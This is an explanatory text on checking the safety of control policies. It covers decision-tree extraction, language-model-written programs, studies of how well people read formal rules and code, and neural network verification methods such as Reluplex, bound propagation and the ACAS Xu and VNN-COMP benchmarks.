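The verifier passes whole regions of states through the tree and a model of the environment. Each question in the tree cuts a region along a straight line, and every state in the resulting piece receives the same action, so the calculation stays manageable. If a region breaks the property, VESPA traces it back to earlier states and starts about half of the next training runs from those states. It then verifies the new tree and repeats the process if necessary.

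The results were best on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a policy proven to reach the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position, and average return rose from 84 to 92. The same loop without counterexamples succeeded in 46 runs, so repeated training and checking accounts for most of the success. The 60 runs began from only six distinct policies.

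Cart-pole was harder. On average, VESPA increased the number of steps it could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no run reached the full 200. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. Average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, perhaps partly because the extra training runs ended at step 200 while the score counted 500 steps.

König and colleagues also used VIPER to extract 21 new trees for cart-pole. None passed verification for 200 steps, and the researchers found actual failed runs for 20 of them. One tree had a nearly perfect average score and failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. The ten-step check used in 2018 would have missed this tree's failures, because the highest-scoring trees all passed the check and failed later.

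### Having a language model write the policy

Skalse proposes that an opaque language model write a readable program, which then does the task. His example is a medical adviser that should never recommend homeopathy. Developers can train a language model not to recommend it and test the model with difficult questions, but they cannot try every possible question. If the model instead writes an expert system, a program that reaches its conclusions through explicit rules, a checker might be able to prove that no input makes the program recommend homeopathy.

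Proving that the expert system never recommends homeopathy is easy if every recommendation comes from a fixed list that excludes it. Proving that the advice is truthful and unbiased, which Skalse also wants, would be much harder. Like the proof about an extracted tree, any guarantee would apply only to the expert system, so it would not help a patient who asked the language model directly.

Several commenters on the proposal doubted that readable programs exist for difficult tasks. All known examples of general intelligence, whether brains or neural networks, are large and messy, and may have no simpler description. Even in chess, a strong player may need to value some odd feature of a position just because it correlates with winning.

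Another objection was that ad hoc rules tend to break on the many unusual cases in interesting tasks. Readable rules would help people understand a failure, but a network trained on examples might fail less often.

Skalse could not name a task on which an expert system would be more robust than such a network, but thought the main problem with expert systems was the labour of building them. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years. Many copies of a language model could put in far more work over a weekend. This would go a long way towards solving the labour problem, but would only partly solve brittleness, because more rules cover more cases but can also interact badly in more ways.

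A second reply, from Skalse, is that if no readable program can do a task, nobody can fully interpret a network that does it either, because a full interpretation would amount to such a program. One commenter added that writing a new program should be no harder than interpreting an existing network, since anyone who managed the interpretation would already have a program. The argument is sound for complete interpretations, but researchers might find a single dangerous mechanism in a network without being able to rewrite the rest as code. Skalse also accepts that a suitable program might exist but be too difficult for a language model to find.

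Many of these objections are weaker if only part of the policy has to be readable. A chess program can use ordinary code to search through possible moves and a small network to evaluate the resulting positions. A language model could also write a thousand short functions that detect features such as whether White still has both bishops. The network could probably be smaller if it took these features as inputs, which would leave less for people to interpret. Skalse agreed that competitive systems would probably need some opaque parts.

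What a checker can prove about a mixed design depends on the network's role. If the vehicle's network chooses an action and a line of code replaces it with "brake" whenever d ≤ v + v²/10, the braking rule holds whatever the network does. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested a design of this kind in games. In an earlier chess competition, illegal moves had caused 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had the same model write code to reject its illegal moves. Every move was then legal in test runs of 145 text games, but the tests did not prove that the code would always reject illegal moves.

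### How well model-written policies perform

Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete policies in Python for 16 one-player games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 playing the games directly with a high level of reasoning. However, GPT-5.2 scored higher in five games and the programs in three, with ties in the other eight. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. The researchers left out two-player games because they are much harder to capture in code. A good policy for them has to anticipate the opponent, which often requires a search during play.

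Direct comparisons with reinforcement learning are more mixed. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write and repeatedly revise a program for landing a simulated spacecraft. The final 59-line program uses different rules at high, middle and low altitude, such as firing the main engine if the craft is falling too fast. It landed successfully 70% of the time, against 60% for a neural policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. But its average reward was 144, against 214 for the PPO policy, because its failures were worse. The researchers scored each candidate program on ten attempts, and if the final figures also come from ten, the difference in success rate is a single landing.

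*COvolve* (2026) reports that neural policies trained with two standard reinforcement learning methods had success rates near zero in its more difficult navigation environments. The language model also had trouble when asked directly for a policy for the hardest environment, and needed to go through a series of easier ones first.

The broadest comparison is *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (November 2026). Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each simulated environment. Codex wrote a policy, tested it and revised it. The finished program then ran without the language model and received the same observations as the neural policies.

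Codex's programs beat reinforcement learning methods that do not model the environment on 15 of 16 tasks, including spacecraft landing. On one navigation puzzle, Codex needed 1,789 steps of practice to reach the target score, while DreamerV3, a neural method that learns its own model of the environment, needed 400,000. DreamerV3 did better on two tasks in which a robot walks on two legs. Codex had a considerable advantage because it could read the tasks' source code, and a real road has no source code to read.

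In a second set of tests, Codex could use recorded data but could not practise. For each group, the table shows Codex's average score and that of the best of six neural methods. A random policy scores roughly 0 and an expert one 100.

| Group of tasks | Codex's programs | Best neural method |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 |
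| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Using a robotic hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The programs did well on tasks that break down into clear decisions, such as which way to turn or what to pick up next, but worse on tasks where the policy has to adjust many joints precisely and continuously. Engineers who choose a readable policy may therefore lose little or no performance in a navigation task but a lot in a walking robot.

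However, a program written by a language model can be hard to check. Given only ten recorded runs of half-cheetah, Codex wrote a policy that uses kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that calculates an action from the recorded examples most similar to the current state. The policy scored about as well as the recorded runs, but it has no short list of rules to read or leaves to check one at a time. Engineers who want a proof would need to restrict the program's form before the model writes it, as Verma and colleagues did with their sketch.

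## When a person can check a policy by reading it

People can read a short tree or program in full without special software. Heitzig welcomed this kind of inspection in the forum exchange, provided that a person can follow both the policy and its environment. Researchers have rarely measured what people can follow, and the few experiments suggest that readers miss a lot.

### A sensible rule that causes a crash

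The faulty tree from the previous section brakes within 15 metres of the obstacle at speeds up to 10 metres per second, and within 50 metres at higher speeds. This seems sensible because the vehicle brakes earlier when it is going faster. A careful reader might even compare these thresholds with the stopping distances at 10 and 20 metres per second and conclude that the tree leaves 5 or 10 metres to spare.

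The vehicle can still crash, because it travels for another second before the policy next chooses an action. The tree doesn't show this delay, so a reader who doesn't know about it has no reason to object to the thresholds.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on similar faults. The researchers planted one bug in each of five short Python functions, and each bug violated only a convention of the function's field. For example, one function called for aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and cycles had passed their limits, although the convention is to act when either has. The AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how much the code revealed about the convention. Human readers who don't know the convention would presumably have the same difficulty.

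### How many cases a reader can cover

A tree with k yes-or-no questions on every path has 2ᵏ leaves, so a full tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves and one of depth 12 has 4,096. At a minute per leaf, the first takes 16 minutes to check and the second takes 68 hours. A reader who makes a mistake on one leaf in a hundred has an 85% chance of checking the smaller tree without a mistake, but will make about 41 mistakes on the larger one. A mistake hides a fault only if it happens on a faulty leaf, but the reader doesn't know which leaves are faulty.

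Most trees are not full, so counting leaves is better than measuring depth. VIPER's 769-node tree for Atari Pong has 385 leaves, and its 9,757-node tree for half-cheetah has 4,879. A short program can also have many cases. Twelve independent "if" statements in a row fit on one page but allow up to 4,096 paths.

Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, argue that a policy must be explicit in form and compact enough for people to read and simulate. Their method simplifies a tree, runs the policy again, and keeps the change only if a statistical test indicates that the return has not fallen. The pruned tree is shorter to read, but a test of return might let the method remove a braking rule that a vehicle rarely needs. The reader should therefore check the tree after all the pruning is done.

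### Judging rules written in temporal logic

Researchers often describe formal rules as easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None had tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran their own experiment, in which 62 adults judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red opponents. Each participant saw a starting position and a set of rules in signal temporal logic that limited which plans the blue team could make. The participant then chose one of three answers: every plan that follows the rules wins, no plan can follow the rules, or some plan follows the rules and loses. Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and earned money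 for correct answers.

The rules appeared as raw formulas, English text with one condition per line, or decision trees. They were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. But the rules were valid in half of the cases, so always answering "valid" would have given about 50%, more than the participants' average.

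Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the main difficulty.

Participants were usually right when the rules were valid but usually wrong when the rules allowed a losing plan, which is more worrying than their average accuracy. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Suppose a rule for the vehicle says only that it must brake at some point before reaching the obstacle. A reader might picture the vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, braking 50 metres away and stopping with 10 metres to spare, but the rule also allows it to start braking 5 metres away and crash.

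Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28). Those who were less familiar were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so in both cases, so an expert's confidence is weak evidence that a set of rules is safe.

### Asking readers to construct examples

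In a follow-up experiment, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results with active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. Participants judged ten sets of rules, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

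One group only read the rules. The other two also had to draw routes for the robot that followed the rules, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the rules.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
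| Drawing routes | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. The results exclude eight people who gave up and four who thought aloud during the task. That left only 13 to 15 people in each group, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Scores were higher than in 2023 partly because guessing was easier. If each participant either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, those who scored 45% with three options would have known about 18% of the answers, and those who scored 65% overall in the follow-up, with two options, would have known about 30%. This calculation is rough because people in the first experiment favoured "valid" when they were unsure.

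Drawing routes may even have misled some participants. In the group without feedback, when the rules allowed the robot to lose, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that followed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to construct examples, but three winning routes do not rule out a losing one. One participant used a better strategy and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not be caught, the participant checked whether it could reach the goal in time. A verifier searches for a counterexample in much the same way.

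Neither experiment tested whether people can check a static policy. The rules in both allowed many plans, and participants had to consider all of them, whereas the vehicle's tree gives one action for each gap and speed. Reading a small tree may therefore be much easier. Participants also worked alone, for a single session each and without a verifier, and few were experts.

The results do apply to an earlier step, when someone has to confirm that a property expresses what people want before a verifier uses it. These properties are often temporal-logic rules like those in the experiments. If readers tend to approve rules that allow a loss, a policy can still lose after a verifier proves that it follows those rules.

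### Measuring whether people understand a policy

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes that studies with human readers are expensive and proposes instead measuring how much time and memory a policy needs to run. These measurements can identify policies that are too large to read. But the faulty braking tree and its repaired version need the same time and memory, so the measurements don't show whether a reader would notice the fault.

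In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a network to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man and fitted a decision tree to its actions. They then gave 50 people the tree and four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose. This tests whether people can follow a tree, which is necessary for checking it but much easier than finding a fault in it.

The questions in the tree had no obvious meaning. Its inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network had computed from the screen, so a typical question was whether feature 13 was at most 0.81. A reader can follow such questions through the tree without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man is about to run into a ghost. The printed tree was also only three levels deep, while the researchers measured the performance of a larger, unpruned one, so reading the printed tree would not check the tree that produced the scores.

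Another approach replaces the human reader with a language model. The LINT score, which Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) introduced in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, works as follows:

1. One language model reads a program and explains it in ordinary language, without going line by line.
2. A second model checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first model writes a new explanation.
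3. A third model tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone, and makes five attempts.
4. The score is the similarity between the original program's behaviour and that of the best attempt.

Without step 2, the first model could pass on the code in disguise. It could even describe a neural network by listing its weights, and the third model could then rebuild the network from a description that no person could understand.

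Bashir, Bowling and Lelis used GPT-4 for all three roles. They first tested the system on ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting a list, and on versions of the same programs from a contest for unreadable code. It rebuilt all the ordinary programs and none of the unreadable ones.

They then tested 20 computer-written policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals in about 94% of situations. Agreement fell to 87% when the researchers added 10 useless lines to each policy, and to 73% with 23 useless lines, which is no better than the agreement between each policy and another picked at random from the 20.

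These results show that LINT responds to deliberate obfuscation, but Bashir and colleagues did not compare it with human understanding. They acknowledge that a language model may know more about a game than the people who are supposed to read the policy. Some evidence on using models in place of people comes from a different task, judging how well examples match written objectives. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.497 between a model's scores and those of 15 people, which means the model's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human ones.

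A more basic limitation of LINT as a safety check is that an unsafe policy can get the highest possible score. If one model explains the faulty braking tree accurately, including the thresholds of 15 and 50 metres, another can rebuild it perfectly. The tree would then get the top score, even though both it and the rebuilt version would cause the same crashes.

### What reviewers catch in code

There is more evidence on how well people review ordinary software. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. Without help, the developers found a median of 50% of the problems in a program. When they started with a review by GPT-4, the median was still 50%.

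GPT-4's own reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers added little to them. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly commented on the lines it had mentioned. Its reviews led them to report more minor problems but did not save them time. Some developers instead received a review that listed every planted problem, and the researchers presented this review as AI-written. These developers usually reported all the planted problems.

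Those figures don't measure how often reviewers find dangerous faults, because most of the planted problems concerned structure or documentation. Only 22% of the planted problems in the Java programs and 36% of those in the Python programs were functional defects. AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4, so a similar experiment might now find a clear benefit. But people may still neglect whatever a better AI reviewer leaves out, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites this experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

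The common tendency to accept a machine's suggestions is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

As a precaution, Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have written their own. Human and AI reviews can complement each other. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the comments human reviewers had made on the same code, while about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

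Believing that an AI wrote a piece of code seems to make people look at it for longer. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-written. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic, but did not measure how many the participants found.

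People probably read code less carefully in everyday work than in a laboratory session. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. At least once, 99% had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers gave 917 students AI-written code with small bugs planted in it. About 90% of the 2,636 sessions ended in success, but the students could test and repair the code as well as read it, so that figure doesn't show how many faults reading alone would catch. None of these studies measured how often people find dangerous faults in an AI-written policy, so a team that relies on reading has to measure this for its own reviewers.

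### Reading the inside of a neural network

Researchers can learn something about how a neural network works, even though it has no list of rules to read. Shapley values, for example, estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. The calculation compares the policy's output with and without that input and averages the difference over combinations of the other inputs. When Qian and colleagues applied the method to networks that land a simulated spacecraft, vertical speed had the most influence. A similar analysis of the vehicle's network might show that the gap matters most, but it would not show whether the network starts braking at 20 metres or at 15.

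Researchers have worked out the complete algorithm inside some very small networks, such as one that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In large language models, they look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. Researchers can also trace some of the steps that lead from a question to a particular answer.

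As of 2026, however, they cannot turn a large network into a complete set of readable rules. The known features don't explain all of the network's activity, and an explanation of one answer may not apply to the next. A reader may find a dangerous mechanism, but failing to find one does not show that there is none. Reading a network can therefore help people find faults and choose what to test, but it can't establish that a policy always brakes in time.

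### Deciding whether reading is enough

Before relying on a human reader, a team can ask four questions about the policy and the person:

1. Can the reader go through every leaf of the tree, or every path through the program, in the time available?
2. Can the reader calculate what each action will lead to?
3. Does the action depend only on things the reader can see? Stored memory, a comfort setting or a separate network that estimates the gap would all be hidden dependencies.
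4. How often does this reader find faults that somebody has planted?

The repaired braking tree does well on the first three questions because it has four leaves, the stopping distance follows from a short formula, and the policy has no memory. A tree with 4,096 leaves fails on the first question, and the Ms. Pac-Man tree fails on the second. Reading policies like these two may still reveal faults, but finding none is weak evidence that they are safe.

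To answer the fourth question, the team can copy policies like the one under review and plant a single fault in some of the copies. In the vehicle's tree, the fault might be a threshold of 15 metres instead of 20, two actions in the wrong order, or a speed in kilometres per hour where it should be in metres per second. The other copies should have no faults, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The reviewers should not know which copies are faulty.

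Suppose the reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted faults. Their measured detection rate is 90%, but with such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. They might miss as few as one fault in a hundred or as many as one in three. If their true rate were 68%, they would catch 18 or more of the 20 only about 2.5% of the time. Even if they had caught all 20, the lower limit would be 83%. Catching all of 100 planted faults would raise it to 96%.

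The team can then estimate the risk that remains after a review. Suppose one policy in ten from this design process has a fault, and the reviewers never reject a good policy. If they catch 90% of faults, about 1.1% of the policies they approve will be faulty. If they catch only 68%, the figure is about 3.4%.

A second reviewer can reduce the risk, especially if the two reviewers tend to miss different faults. If each misses 10% of faults independently, only 1% will get past both. But both will approve the thresholds of 15 and 50 metres if neither knows that the vehicle makes just one decision per second. The planted faults should therefore include some that a reader can find only by knowing how the vehicle works. If all 20 were reversed actions, reviewers who caught 18 might still not notice that the thresholds fail to allow for the second between decisions.

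## Proving properties of a neural network's single decisions

Engineers can't read a neural network leaf by leaf, as they can a decision tree, so they need a verifier to prove its properties. For the vehicle, the verifier has to show that no input in X, the set of gaps and speeds that require braking, leads to an output in Y, the set of outputs where "keep speed" scores at least as high as "brake".

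### The ReLU unit

Most verifiers can handle networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each input by a stored weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. It outputs the total z if that is positive and zero otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The unit is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. Finding the network's largest output is hard because some units switch between these states. If every unit stayed in one state, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and its largest output would be easy to find.

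A network with two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The property is that y never exceeds 3. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, y is 1 + 1 = 2, and when x₁ = x₂ = 1, y is 2 + 0 = 2. These results suggest that the property holds, but they don't prove it for other inputs.

### Searching every case

Each unit is either active or inactive, so there are four cases, and in each one the output is a linear formula.

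| First unit | Second unit | Output | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

No case allows an output above 2, so the property holds, and the true maximum is 2. This method is sound and complete, but the number of cases doubles with each added ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

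*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. For the small network, it would look for values that satisfy all the network's equations and also make y greater than 3. It stores each unit's total and output as separate variables, which may temporarily break the ReLU rule. The program then repairs these violations one at a time, though each repair may create another elsewhere. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. Values that meet all the conditions at once are a counterexample, and the property is true if every branch ends in a contradiction.

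Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable as it works. Once it establishes that a unit's total must be positive, it can treat that unit as active and never split it. Katz and colleagues often found in their main experiments that splitting about 10% of the units fixed the state of all the others.

In a comparison with five general-purpose solvers, Reluplex answered all eight simple questions about networks with 300 ReLUs, taking at most 93 seconds on each. None of the other solvers answered more than three, even with four hours per question.

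### Bounding the output

A faster approach is to calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which works through the network one layer at a time. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2, and their sum lies between 0 and 4.

That range is an over-approximation. The output could reach 4 only if both units produced 2 at once, but the first produces 2 only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units separately, so it includes this impossible combination.

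What a verifier can conclude depends on how the over-approximation relates to the unsafe set:

- If they do not overlap, no input can produce an unsafe output, so the property is proved.
- If the over-approximation lies entirely inside the unsafe set, every input produces an unsafe output, so the property is false.
- If they overlap only partly, the verifier cannot tell whether the unsafe part contains real outputs or only impossible ones.

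Here the unsafe set is everything above 3 and the range is 0 to 4, so the result is inconclusive. Marzari and colleagues give a stricter rule in their survey, that a policy violates a property if and only if the over-approximation lies wholly inside the unsafe set. The "if" is correct, but the "only if" is not, because a policy that acted unsafely on half of its inputs would then count as having no violation.

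Linear bound propagation gives tighter results because it keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. When z runs from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, which joins its two ends. Replacing both units with this line gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the property is proved without examining any cases.

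Verifiers often store such relationships as a zonotope, the set of points that can be reached from a centre point by moving limited amounts along a list of directions. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a zonotope with one variable is an interval, but with two or more it can also record how the variables change together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes that a ReLU adds no error to a zonotope if its total never changes sign. If the total can be positive or negative, the zonotope can only approximate the unit, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

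For the vehicle's network, the verifier can subtract the score for "brake" from the score for "keep speed" and compute an upper bound on the difference. Suppose it considers speeds from 10 to 11 metres per second and gaps up to 23.1 metres. An upper bound of −0.4 would prove that the vehicle always brakes in this range. An upper bound of 0.2 would not prove it, though the vehicle might still always brake. If the lower bound were also above zero, the vehicle would keep its speed at all of those inputs.

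Bounding the difference between two actions' scores works better than bounding each score separately. If "brake" ranges from 1 to 5 and "keep speed" from 0 to 4, the ranges overlap even if "brake" always scores exactly one point higher.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part. Suppose it splits x₂ at zero in the small network and bounds each half using only intervals. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, the two limits swap and y is still at most 3. The two halves cover every input, so this proves the property.

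The choice of which input to split affects how much the bounds improve. If the verifier splits x₁ instead, the half from 0 to 1 still has a bound of 4. Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits needed. After the split at x₂ = 0, linear bounds limit the output to 8/3, or about 2.67, which would be enough to prove a stricter limit of 2.7.

Splitting the inputs does not always lead to an answer. Suppose the limit were exactly 2, which the network also satisfies. If the verifier cuts the range of x₂ into pieces of width w, intervals give a bound of 2 + w, which approaches 2 as w shrinks but never reaches it. Splitting on whether each unit is active proves the limit in four cases. A complete verifier for ReLU networks must therefore be able to split on the units or use an exact solver at the end.

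The strongest current tools combine these methods. The α,β-CROWN verifier won the 2026 edition of an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). It uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds, then tightens them as far as possible. If the bounds are still inconclusive, it splits the problem and uses the extra information from each split to tighten them further.

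### Why no known method is always fast

The question of whether a counterexample exists is in the class NP because a counterexample is quick to check. Katz and colleagues report that for ReLU networks this question is NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP can be turned into a question about a ReLU network.

Some networks in the competition illustrate this by encoding puzzles in which each variable is true (1) or false (0), and each rule requires at least one of three conditions to hold. A single ReLU can represent the rule "a or b or c", because ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if all three are false and 0 if any of them is true. The outputs of one such unit per rule add up to 0 only when all the rules hold. Further units exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Determining whether the total can be 0 therefore solves the puzzle.

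A method that was fast for every ReLU network would therefore be fast for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Four tools solved all 100 of the competition's puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables, within the time limits. But engineers cannot count on getting an answer, and increasing the time limit tenfold may not help. Many verifiers for large networks are incomplete. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that they are usually still sound but sometimes return no answer.

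Engineers can train a network in a way that makes a verifier more likely to reach an answer. Some training methods calculate bounds during training and penalise the network when the bounds are loose. One set of competition problems comes from image classifiers trained this way. The standard version of one classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images a verifier could also prove that no small change to the image would produce a wrong label. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the share with a proof fell to 60.3%. With 1,000 seconds for each image, the verifier ran out of time on 14% of images for the wider network, compared with 7% for the standard one.

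### Nine years of checking aircraft advisories

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a table that took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It receives five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

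One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Like the vehicle's braking rule, it forbids one action throughout a region of inputs. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

In 2017, Reluplex proved one form of this property for 42 networks in a total of 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network. It needed an average of 1,240 splits for each, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. Other properties took much longer, including one that took just over 50 hours to prove for a single network. Reluplex reached the time limit without determining whether a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

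Some properties turned out to be false. One was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The counterexamples therefore showed that the property was too strict.

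The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties. Four properties were checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, making 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled every problem, including the property on which Reluplex had run out of time. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

Newer hardware accounts for some of this progress, since all three tools used graphics processors, but nnenum also proved all 139 true properties on ordinary processors. Branch and bound also made a large difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competitor that used linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54.

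### The scale reached in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists seven tools and 16 sets of problems in the regular track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

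Finding a counterexample is usually easier than proving that there is none. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by repeatedly changing an input in whichever direction makes the output worse. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many as the winner.

The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to how difficult a network is to verify. Difficulty also depends on the number of inputs that can vary, the size of the region and the type of unit. This table shows some of the winner's results.

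| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Is the advisory appropriate? | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Does the output stay on one side of a given number? | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Does the generated image show a vehicle at the requested distance? | 20 of 21 |
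| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Can a small change to the image change its label? | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Can a small change to the image change its label? | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Can a small change to the image change its label? | 123 of 200 |

For the largest network, each proof covers only small changes to one image. If the vehicle used a camera, such a proof would show that slight noise in one photograph of an obstacle could not change the vehicle's action. It would not cover a photograph of the same obstacle taken in the rain or from a metre further back.

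Another set of problems, which may offer a way to cover more images, concerns a network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The researchers placed an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network takes only four numbers as input: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then check a range of positions and headings without considering every possible image. The winner settled all 60 problems in this set, but the proofs apply to real images only if the generator can produce every image that the camera might see.

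The overall figure of 94% does not predict how often a verifier will succeed on a new network. A set of problems enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the tools' developers can choose settings for each set. The winner settled only 38 of the 60 problems from classifiers trained for verification, a set in which the organisers deliberately included many hard cases.

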